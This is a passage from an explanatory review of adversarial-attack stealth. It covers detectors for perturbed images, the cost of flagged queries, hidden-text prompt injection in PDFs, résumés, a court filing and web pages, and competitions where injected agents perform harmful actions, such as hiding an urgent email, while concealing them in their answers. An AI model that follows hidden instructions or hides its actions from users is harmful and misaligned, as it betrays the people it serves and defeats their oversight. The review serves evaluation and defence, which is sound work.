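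The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector for ε that flags an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. This detector is also impractically slow, and it may reject some clean images that the classifier labels correctly. The proof requires a point halfway between the clean and the altered input, which exists under the usual norms but may not under some other measures of distance.

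The result depends on several assumptions. The measure of distance must be a metric, which means among other things that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The L0, L2 and L∞ norms satisfy this, but the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't. The detector's claimed accuracy must also apply to every attack within the budget, not just those tested. And the reduction doesn't apply to attackers who make an input from scratch, whether suspicious or harmless-looking, without staying close to a clean one.

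The proof does not rule out a practical detector that is much better than any practical classifier. Unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier, and then a surprisingly good detector would be less suspicious. Tramèr doubts this, because a shortage of training data seems to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computing power. Defences with mathematical guarantees give his view some indirect support. One classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separate detector reached 37% at 8/255, almost exactly as the reduction would predict.

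### Watching a series of queries

Hundreds of nearly identical pictures from one account can reveal a black-box attacker's search, even if the final picture looks harmless. Even a detector that checks each input separately can help reveal the search. Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 20% to 25% of adversarial inputs that had failed to fool the classifier, compared with 4% to 8% of clean pictures. For colour pictures, the rate for failed inputs is based on fewer than 30 such inputs per data set.

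Other detectors are designed to recognise the attacker's search. For each query, they store a fingerprint, a short list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. They compare each new fingerprint with recent ones and raise an alarm if too many are too close. Someone using an app to identify plants might send three photographs of the same rose, but would be unlikely to send 300 that differ only in faint noise.

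Small chances of detection add up over a search. If a detector has a 5% chance of flagging each of 225 queries, and the chances are independent, the probability that it flags none is about 1 in 100,000. False alarms add up too. At a rate of 0.1% per query, an honest user who uploads 1,000 photographs has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Evaluators should report detection and false alarm rates per account or per search, and test the detector on realistic series of clean queries, including repeated uploads and bursts of similar photographs.

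The result also depends on how long the detector stores queries and whether it compares them across accounts. An attacker who uses several accounts may escape a detector that examines each one separately. An attacker who develops the perturbation on a substitute model may need only one query to the real system. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, add that newer attacks can evade detectors that look for similar queries, although a sudden rise in traffic may still look suspicious.

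### What a flagged query costs

Researchers used to compare these attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for systems that look for prohibited content. A harmless upload costs the attacker almost nothing, while one that the system recognises as prohibited may lead to a suspended account. They propose the formula

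cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged)

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flag. Here the target model itself does the flagging, by assigning the query to a prohibited class. No separate detector is necessary.

The researchers first tested existing attacks on ImageNet, treating each picture's correct class as prohibited. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a typical perturbation size of 8/255 in the L∞ norm or 10 in the L2 norm.

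| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |

Half or more of the queries were flagged because the attacks repeatedly test pictures on both sides of the point where the model's answer changes. Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions that use more harmless queries to avoid flagged ones. On a commercial detector of sexual images, the original RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The new version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. It is therefore worse when measured by total queries alone, but better if each flag counts about as much as an additional query.

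Debenedetti and colleagues used platform rules to estimate how much more a flagged query hurts an attacker than a harmless one. Facebook restricted accounts for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put up to 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these limits, they estimate that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as harmful to the attacker. At seven violations per account, the original RayS attack would use up 25 accounts and the new version 12.

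Avoiding flags is much less worthwhile for attacks with a small L2 norm. The quieter version of HopSkipJump reduced the number of flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but needed more than 1.1 million queries in total. That trade helps the attacker only if a flag is worse than about 3,300 ordinary queries, which is in the middle of the estimated range. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes attacks that balance flagged and ordinary queries instead of only avoiding flags, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

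*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, which is a fair criticism of calling such attacks stealthy. The 79 flags against the commercial detector would also be hard to miss if they came from one account. The test counted flags but didn't measure whether a platform would have stopped the attack, because it used a paid service that is meant to receive prohibited pictures and doesn't punish customers for sending them. The perturbations, at 32/255, were noticeable to people too.

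Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting the total number of queries and the number flagged separately, so that readers can apply their own costs. Stating how many accounts the attacker used and when the first flag appeared would also help support a stealth claim.

### Compression, detection and human inspection

Panebianco and colleagues tested four attacks, including their own, ECLIPSE, on three requirements at once: surviving compression, avoiding an automatic detector and looking unaltered to people. Each attack altered photographs of cats to make a classifier label them as dogs, using the classifier's confidence but without access to its internals.

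For the first requirement, they compressed the pictures as JPEG files, as many websites do. A picture passed if its confidence score for "dog" fell by less than 0.05. For the second, they trained a separate detector for each attack to recognise that attack's traces in a picture's frequency spectrum, which shows how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains. For the third, they asked 127 people to rate pictures from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible").

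| Attack | Survived compression | AUC of the detector | Rated 0 or 1 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

No attack was best on all three measures. People rated SimBA-DCT's pictures much like unaltered ones, but compression spoiled nearly all of them. The Square Attack survived compression almost as often as ECLIPSE, but both people and the detector easily spotted it. With 150 pictures per attack, the difference between 18.7% and 15.3% is five pictures and could easily be due to chance.

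The paper's conclusion gives ECLIPSE a success rate of 89% after compression, but this counts every picture whose confidence score fell by less than 0.3, and many of those may no longer have fooled the classifier. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" exceeds 0.5, so a picture's score could fall from just over 0.5 to nearly 0.2 and the picture would still count. By the stricter measure, fewer than one in five pictures survived.

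Panebianco and colleagues trained the detector on ECLIPSE itself, so its failure is stronger evidence of stealth than a ready-made detector's would be. It caught only 1% of the adversarial pictures. Its accuracy was still 87%, because it labelled almost every picture clean and most of them were. Its AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. The researchers call this "perfect stealthiness", but they tried only one type of detector. Another type might look at different features or at the queries. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, and the researchers didn't test whether a detector that compares recent queries would notice them.

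The figures in the table also can't be combined into one success rate. The compression and detector tests used an L∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, while the survey used pictures with half that budget. People would probably have noticed the stronger perturbations more often, and the weaker ones might have survived compression less often. To find out how many pictures meet all three requirements, an evaluator would have to run every test on the same set, using compressed versions for the survey and the detector test if people and the detector would receive those in practice.

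## Instructions that a language model reads and people do not see

A web page or PDF can contain text that never appears on the screen but that a language model receives along with the rest. Someone reading the page can't notice this text, however closely they look, though a simple program may find it immediately. An altered photograph is different because people and the model receive the same picture, so the attacker depends on people overlooking the change.

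Attackers can use hidden text for indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions to a language model in content that it reads while working for someone else. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to summarise a résumé that contains an instruction to praise the applicant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that many applications combine the developer's instructions and outside content in a single text, with no reliable way to separate them. The model may then treat the instruction in the résumé as part of its task.

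An instruction on a page can work on a language model without being hidden. Hiding it matters only if someone who would object will read the page.

### What is displayed and what is extracted

A PDF can contain instructions for drawing a page as well as text that software extracts separately. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, points out that the extractable text is usually useful because it lets people search a document, copy passages and use assistive technologies. But the extracted text doesn't have to match the page. Schlegel, a judge, asks in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether court software sometimes takes in one document while the judge reads another.

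Web pages have even more places for text that people do not see. A server sends the browser headers, which contain technical information, and then the page itself, usually in HTML, a format that uses tags to describe structure and appearance. The browser displays only part of what the server sends. What the model receives depends on how the application prepares the page.

| Part of the page | Person using a browser | Text with the tags removed | Full HTML | HTML and headers | Visible text only |
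|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comment in the HTML | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instruction in a header | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Removing the HTML tags from a page deletes comments and headers but keeps white text, and the model gets no information that the text was white. To extract only the visible text, an application has to render the page first, then either run text recognition on the image or check which parts a person could see.

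An evaluation of hidden text should state how the application extracts text. If the hidden text never reaches the model, the attack will fail, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model resisted it.

### Ways of hiding text

There are four main classes of hidden text, and each calls for a different check.

| Class | Why a reader misses it | How an inspector can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Styling | The text is tiny, has the colour of the background, or is covered or off the page | Compare the extracted text with the displayed page |
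| Metadata, comments and headers | The viewing program doesn't display them | Examine the file or the server's full response |
| Invisible characters | They have no visible shape | List the character codes |
| Image rescaling | Words become legible only after software shrinks a picture | Look at the version that the model receives |

Computers store each character as a number, and some numbers stand for invisible characters. *Bad Characters* (2021) showed that these characters, along with letters that look alike but have different numbers, can mislead translation programs and classifiers without visibly changing the text. A program can easily list the invisible characters, but deleting them all would damage ordinary writing, since Persian spelling uses one of them and another joins several symbols into a single emoji. An evaluator who tests only on plain English text will probably underestimate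 the rate of false alarms.

Image-rescaling attacks work because many applications shrink large pictures before a model receives them. If a program reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping one pixel in 16, the other 15 have no effect on the result. The small picture can therefore show something that is hard to see in the large one. Averaging neighbouring pixels makes the attack harder but doesn't always prevent it. A moderator who checks the uploaded file would need to see the smaller version too.

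### Résumés with hidden text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, the largest study of hidden text in real documents. They built two detectors that rely on the difference between the displayed page and the extracted text.

The rule-based detector looks for text that is very small, nearly the same colour as its background or barely visible on the rendered page. A language model then judges whether the text is an attempt to manipulate the screening. The comparison detector gives a model the extracted text and pictures of the pages, and prompts it to identify which words are missing from the pictures.

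Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the comparison detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither detector flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

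Harmless leftovers, such as decorative text and watermark fragments, caused most of the rule-based detector's false alarms. The comparison detector sometimes reported that visible text was missing.

These figures imply that the two detectors together found about 724 manipulated résumés. The rule-based detector found roughly 683 of these, or 94%, and flagged only about 0.2% of clean résumés. A program can therefore easily detect hidden text that a recruiter would almost certainly miss. The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per résumé, compared with 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 for the comparison detector.

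The 94% figure covers only manipulated résumés that at least one detector found. The hand check of 100 unflagged résumés is too small to show how many both detectors missed. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 of the 61,151. In that case, the rule-based detector would have found only 27% of all manipulated résumés. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 hand checks with no finds. A quarter of the résumés in this data set was also left out of the comparison, mainly because unusually long ones exceeded the time limit, and long documents may be good places to hide text.

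Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors for prompt injection, which scan the extracted text without checking whether it is visible. The test set contained 100 manipulated and 9,900 apparently clean résumés. The false alarm rates below are approximations calculated from the published precision (the share of flagged résumés that were manipulated).

| Detector | Manipulated résumés flagged | Clean résumés flagged | Inspector's advantage |
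|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7% | 0.05% | 7 points |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 0.06% | 5 points |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 97% | −10 points |

DataSentinel flagged nearly everything. The other two missed most of the manipulated résumés because the hidden text usually contained no instructions. It listed skills or described work experience, so it read like the rest of the résumé. These results can't be compared with those of the two new detectors because the researchers chose only manipulated résumés that both new detectors had already flagged.

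### What the 1% includes

Zhang and colleagues ran the rule-based detector on the full collection and flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. They call this a conservative lower bound, but the count also includes false alarms. About 86% of the flags checked by hand were correct, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 0.9% before adding any résumés the detector missed.

The 1% is the share of résumés flagged for hidden content, and more than 90% of those contained no explicit instruction. Only about 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the collection, contained instructions. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a news item about the study, incorrectly says that at least 1% did.

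Applicants were hiding keywords before language models became common in recruitment. The researchers found cases from 2019, when the likely target was a conventional search program. They count these as prompt injections too, which is defensible when studying whether applicants try to manipulate software, but misleads readers about how often applicants give instructions to a language model.

Duke University also describes the trend as accelerating quickly. In the longer-running data set, the share of flagged résumés rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share also declined in the other data set, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés grew because more people applied. That count may matter to an employer with a fixed number of reviewers, but the share is the measure of how common the practice is among applicants.

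An applicant can also try to influence a model with text that any recruiter can read. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies subtle self-promotional text that adds no new qualifications. Self-praise is common in résumés, so this text only has to be non-suspicious. A detector that looks for differences between the page and the extracted text would not flag it.

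### From peer review to a courtroom

Zhang and colleagues mention an example from outside recruitment, in which authors used prompt injection to manipulate peer review in 2025. The practice came to light that July through prompts in preprints (papers published before peer review).

In a 2026 US court case, people found hidden text in a legal filing. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, a plaintiff without a lawyer had inserted instructions in white 3-point type telling any AI model to side with the filing. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* dates the motion to 24 July, and Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, dates the Connecticut court's decision to 6 August.

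The court found the hidden text without a scanner, after someone noticed that two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's other documents and looked more closely. The invisible words had left visible gaps. A test that measures only whether people can read the hidden words would miss this kind of detection. Participants should see the complete document, and the clean controls should include pages with ordinary gaps.

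The judge said that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the attack had no target. He still punished the plaintiff, because a filing should not carry a secret second message. The case could continue, but the plaintiff now has to file on paper. Discovery can harm an attacker who must keep dealing with the same institution, even if the attack could never have worked.

Requiring documents on paper is a simple way to extract only visible text. White letters print without ink, so a scan of the page won't contain them. The plaintiff reasonably objected that light grey text could survive printing and scanning. Text recognition software may then pick up faint letters that a judge overlooks. A digital system that extracts only visible text has the same problem and needs a threshold for how faint the text may be, preferably one based on what people can read.

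Extracting only visible text has other drawbacks. It can remove picture descriptions that blind users rely on and menus that appear only after a click, and it does not remove instructions that are in plain sight. But it works well against invisible text, because the model never receives that text. Unlike a scanner, which has to recognise each attempt, this method removes hidden text whether or not anyone meant harm.

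404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. Its decision went against the plaintiff, and when asked about prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the instructions and ignored them. One run is weak evidence, and a model's account of what influenced it may be wrong. A better test would be to submit the motion many times, with and without the hidden text, and compare the decisions.

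### Hidden instructions on the web

Two studies have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions to AI systems. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) used versions of the archive with 2 to 3 billion pages each. The researchers searched for phrases typical of such instructions, used Google's Gemini model to check whether each phrase was out of place, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection often quote examples.

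Google reports that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no absolute numbers. If the numbers were small, such as a rise from 50 cases to 66, the increase could easily be due to chance. Google found little sophistication and attributed many cases to individual website authors who were experimenting or playing pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that the security company Forcepoint found instructions for making payments, but neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

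Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the archive for October 2025, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as instructions to AI systems, so most matches from a scanner that relied on these phrases alone would have been false positives.

The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (the servers that provide the pages). The practice was therefore rare in this sample and concentrated on very few hosts, although Khodayari and colleagues call it widespread. The true number is probably higher, because their list of phrases would miss unusual wording and many instructions in other languages. They also found 3,312 instances through two search services for internet-connected devices, but they retrieved only results that matched their phrases, so these instances can't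 be used to estimate how common the practice is.

Across all sources, 54 templates account for 95% of the 15,387 instances. The table groups the instructions by what their authors wanted to achieve, and an instruction can belong to more than one category.

| Purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
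| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secret information | 13 |

Website operators placed about 80% of the instructions on their own sites. They don't need to evade their own moderators, and visitors are mostly indifferent, so the instructions' persistence is weak evidence of stealth. Of the archived pages from a year earlier, 66% already contained instructions, but many operators may have just left them in place.

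### Invisible is not always concealed

Khodayari and colleagues classify 87% of the instructions as non-visible, a figure that combines two quite different groups. One group, about 70%, was in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Someone who puts a message to AI systems in a header may just be using a channel meant for software, and anyone who examines the server's response can easily find the message.

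The evidence of deliberate hiding is stronger for instructions within the page itself. The researchers opened these pages in January 2026 and found that 2,703 of the 4,608 instructions were hidden and 236 were visible, so 92% of those they could still check were hidden. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load.

Some of these instructions may have been visible to people. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility standard for comfortable reading. Medium grey text on a white page falls just short of this, but most people can read it. They also counted text outside the visible part of the browser window, which may include text that people could reach by scrolling. Many instructions used several hiding techniques at once, so it is hard to say how much a stricter definition would reduce the total.

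By comparison, the résumé detector's colour rule flags only text that almost matches its background. Text that is "hidden" under one study's definition can be clearly legible under the other's, so the two studies can't be combined into a single estimate of how much hidden text there is. A small test with readers would be a good way to set the threshold. The evaluator could show them text at several contrasts and sizes and record how often they notice it while looking at the page for another reason.

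### How often models followed the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different instructions from the web on 13 models. For each instruction, they gave every model the page in four forms and asked for a summary, which makes 5,200 runs. Failed runs in the table produced an error, usually because the page was too long for the model.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Run failed |
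|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of the plain-text instructions, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The 8% figure represents 24 of 300 runs (three models with 100 instructions each), so its margin of error is at least 3 percentage points.

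The researchers warn that a low rate doesn't necessarily mean resistance, because a model that fails can't follow any instructions. But failures explain little of the difference, since excluding them raises the rate to only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. Khodayari and colleagues propose a more likely explanation, that tags and other markup help a model recognise that an instruction is not part of the normal page.

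The 8% may also understate the risk for instructions that reach the model. Plain text doesn't include headers, which held about half of all the instructions found. If the sample of 100 included some of these, the model couldn't have followed them from the plain text. An evaluator should report how many of the instructions were in the model's input and calculate the success rate for those separately.

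All four forms in this experiment, including plain text, contained text that was invisible on the page, so the results don't show how well extracting only the visible text works. They do suggest that removing the tags but keeping all the text, a common partial measure, can be worse than leaving the page as it is.

Closed-source models flagged the hidden instruction in 25.1% of runs, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, a model produced a warning about the instruction but still followed it, so a test should record both whether a model flags the instruction and whether it follows it.

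Most of these hidden instructions would have had obvious effects. A user who asks for a summary and gets random numbers will notice that something is wrong and could discard the answer.

### When the answer hides what the agent did

Hidden effects are a greater concern with agents, language models that can act through tools, for example by sending emails or changing files. The user may see only the agent's final answer. If it sounds normal, the user may not realise that the agent also followed someone else's instructions.

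Howard tested two agents, Claude and Codex, with a mathematics quiz that had five visible problems, an optional challenge and a sixth problem hidden in the PDF's text. Both agents solved the sixth problem and said that it wasn't on the visible page. Neither visibly followed the other hidden instructions, such as a request to identify itself. Howard ran each agent only once with the hidden text and once without, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. But the test shows that an agent can act on hidden text and still tell the user about it.

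In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks whose effect has to stay hidden. They report on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep its final answer from revealing this.

In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. An attack in a marketing email causes the agent to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a summary that looks normal and misses the deadline. In other scenarios, the agent writes code or operates a website through its screen.

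For most scenarios, the organisers used two checks. A program searched the agent's actions for the harmful one, and a language model judged from the final answer whether the agent had concealed it and met any other conditions. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers judged seven of the 41 scenarios on the action alone, so in some of these successes the agent may not have concealed the harmful action.

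The results for four models show how much the second check matters. For the Claude models, the rate of harmful actions is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Harmful action | Share of those that also passed the check of the answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
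| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about eight times as likely as Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out the harmful action (16% versus 2%), but 17 times as likely to do so and also pass the check of the answer. A user who read the answers carefully would therefore have had a better chance of catching the attack with Opus. If the harm is immediate and can't be undone, though, the rates of harmful action matter more, because noticing the attack afterwards doesn't help.

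*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the covert success rate as the share of all runs in which the injected task succeeds and the agent's final answer doesn't reveal it. The last column of the table is close to this measure, but the 53% for Gemini is not, because it leaves out the runs in which the agent did nothing harmful. A paper that reports only the share of successes that stayed hidden could make a rare attack look common.

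### What the competition's rates mean

The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is an average over all attempts, including early drafts that participants discarded, so it is not the chance that a finished attack will work. When the organisers repeated attacks that had already succeeded, models from the Claude and GPT families followed them again at least half of the time. An attacker who has found a working attack can therefore expect a much higher success rate in the same situation. The organisers also tried 2,679 successful attacks from the whole competition on every model that could process them, and 2.5% worked on Opus.

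In other ways, participants had an easier task than most real attackers would. They could see the user's conversation with the agent and knew which harmful action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to switch off additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. That is reasonable for the models and participants in the test, but better attackers could exceed it.

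The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave quite differently. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't part of the competition, followed 16% of the repeated attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement may be because participants hadn't designed any of the attacks for the newer model. An evaluator should rerun the test on the current model and give attackers time to adapt to it.

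The language model that checked the answers is also only a stand-in for users. It had a description of the scenario, which made signs of an attack easier to detect. A busy user could easily overlook a brief mention of an unexpected action, so the results may understate how many attacks would go unnoticed. On the other hand, a user who already knows about the contract deadline might wonder why the agent didn't mention it.

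A test with people could settle whether users can detect an attack from an agent's answers. Participants would read answers from attacked and ordinary runs and say whether the agent had done anything they hadn't asked for. The ordinary runs are necessary because agents also make mistakes without any attack.

### Action logs and confirmation requests

Many agents keep a log of their actions, which can reveal what the final answer leaves out. In the email scenario, the log would show that the agent marked the message as read. The competition offers good evidence that such traces exist, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program identified the harmful action from what the agent had done, without relying on what the agent said.

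But that program was written to look for a specific action, and a user wouldn't know which action to look for. Dziemian and colleagues argue that logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A shorter log might help, such as one that lists only the actions that changed something and omits what the agent only read. If the agent operates a screen, the log would also need to include what each mouse click did, because most people would learn little from a list of clicks.

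A confirmation request lets the user prevent the harm before the agent acts. It should display the action itself, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, instead of the agent's description of it, because the attack may have influenced that description. Even then, the request may not look suspicious. The harmful actions in the competition were closely related to the agent's task. For example, if a user asks an agent to fix a bug and the attacker wants it to insert a security flaw, the user will expect a request to edit the file.

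Asking people to approve minor actions would also annoy them, and they might start approving requests without reading them, much as researchers expected phone owners to get used to warning beeps. An agent that asks only before making payments or deleting files would not have asked before marking the email as read.

An evaluator can compare the options by giving different groups of participants the answer alone, the answer with a full log, the answer with a short list of changes, or a confirmation request before each important action. Each group should see both attacked and ordinary runs. For confirmation requests, a refusal counts as a flag. If participants refuse 5% of harmful requests and 1% of ordinary ones, the inspector's advantage is only 4 percentage points, even though participants were shown every harmful action before it happened.

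## Reporting attack success and detection together

In most scenarios of the competition on AI agents, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Papers on images and text usually report separate figures for how often inputs fool the model and how often they escape notice. An attacker needs the same input to do both, and readers can't tell from separate figures how often that happens.

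### The joint success rate

The joint success rate is the share of all inputs that both fool the model and pass inspection. The table shows a hypothetical test of 1,000 adversarial inputs.

| | Pass inspection | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the model | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| Don't fool the model | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is 80% and 30% of the inputs pass inspection, but the joint success rate, the share of inputs that both fool the model and pass, is only 15%. Multiplying the two rates gives 24%, which would be correct only if inputs that fool the model passed as often as the others. Here, 19% of the inputs that fool the model pass inspection, compared with 75% of the inputs that don't fool it.

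A reader who knows only that 800 of 1,000 inputs succeed as attacks and 300 pass inspection can still work out limits on how many do both. At least 100 must, because 800 and 300 add up to 100 more than the number of inputs. At most 300 can, because only 300 pass inspection. The joint rate is therefore between 10% and 30%.

Multiplying the attack success rate by the share of inputs that pass inspection gives the right result if the inspector examines only inputs that fooled the model. In the example, 80% of inputs fool the model and 18.75% of those pass inspection, so 15% do both. A paper should therefore state which inputs the inspector examined.

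### Why the most effective inputs are often the most visible

A stronger perturbation is more likely to fool the model, but people are also more likely to notice it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that human viewers spotted most altered pictures at perturbation budgets of 4/255 or more, and over 80% at 8/255.

Transfer attacks, which attackers design on a substitute model, show the same pattern even at a fixed budget. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the more successful ones looked worse. Attacks tend to push many colour values to the limit, which produces coloured speckles and rings around edges.

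Dai and colleagues argue that this conflict comes from comparing attacks at a fixed budget. A strong attack may need only a small budget to match the success rate that a weak one reaches with a large budget, and it may then look better. They recommend comparing attacks over a range of budgets. Their evidence consists of calculated quality measures, but the same approach works with inspectors, as in this invented example:

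| Budget | Fool the model | Share of those that pass inspection | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 16/255 | 90% | 15% | 13.5% |

An evaluator who tested only the largest budget would report less than half of what this attacker could achieve.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 346 people for six attacks that recolour pictures or alter them with an image generator. Participants rated each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"), and every altered picture they saw had fooled the target network. The results suggest that more successful attacks were easier to notice, although the paper concludes that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with how well it escapes notice. NCF fooled the network most often (92.2% of the time) and had the worst average rating (−1.69),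 while AdvPP fooled it least often (8.1%) and had the best (−0.52). The rank correlation between success and visibility is 0.83, but this is based on only six attacks.

Among pictures from the same attack, however, Fazlija and colleagues found almost no relationship between a picture's rating and how many of four additional networks it fooled, with rank correlations from −0.16 to 0.08. No general correction can therefore turn separate rates of attack success and detection into a joint rate, so the evaluator has to record both results for each input.

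### The Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses part of an image generator to convert a picture into a compact code, alters the code and converts it back. The resulting changes are smoother than ordinary pixel noise. Eight participants judged whether individual pictures were original or modified, without the originals for comparison. They saw 50 clean pictures and 50 from each of four attacks.

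The last three columns of the table give each attack's average success rate against nine networks, including the one the researchers used to design it. Each column is for a different design network.

| Pictures | Judged original | Success: ResNet-50 | Success: ResNet-152 | Success: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | – | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 65.7% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 52.2% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
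| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 89.9% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 67.5% |

The new attack had the highest success rates, but participants flagged 81% of its pictures, compared with 43% of DiffAttack's and 8.5% of the clean ones. Subtracting the clean rate gives the inspector an advantage of about 73 points against the new attack and 35 against DiffAttack. Participants left 57% of DiffAttack's pictures unflagged, which is above the 50% that Shaar and colleagues give as the chance level, but the better comparison is with the 91.5% of clean pictures left unflagged.

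The paper doesn't give a joint success rate or say which network the researchers used to design the pictures in the user study. The table shows the possible joint rates in each case, assuming these pictures were typical of the 1,000 in the success test.

| Network used to design the attack | Latent Transfer Attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9–19% | 8–51% |
| ResNet-152 | 11–19% | 17–57% |
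| VGG-16 | 17–19% | 23–57% |

If the pictures came from VGG-16, DiffAttack must have had the higher joint rate, although its success rate was a third lower. If they came from one of the other two networks, the ranges overlap and either attack could have had the higher rate. An attacker might therefore prefer DiffAttack when people will inspect the inputs, but would choose the new attack when nobody will.

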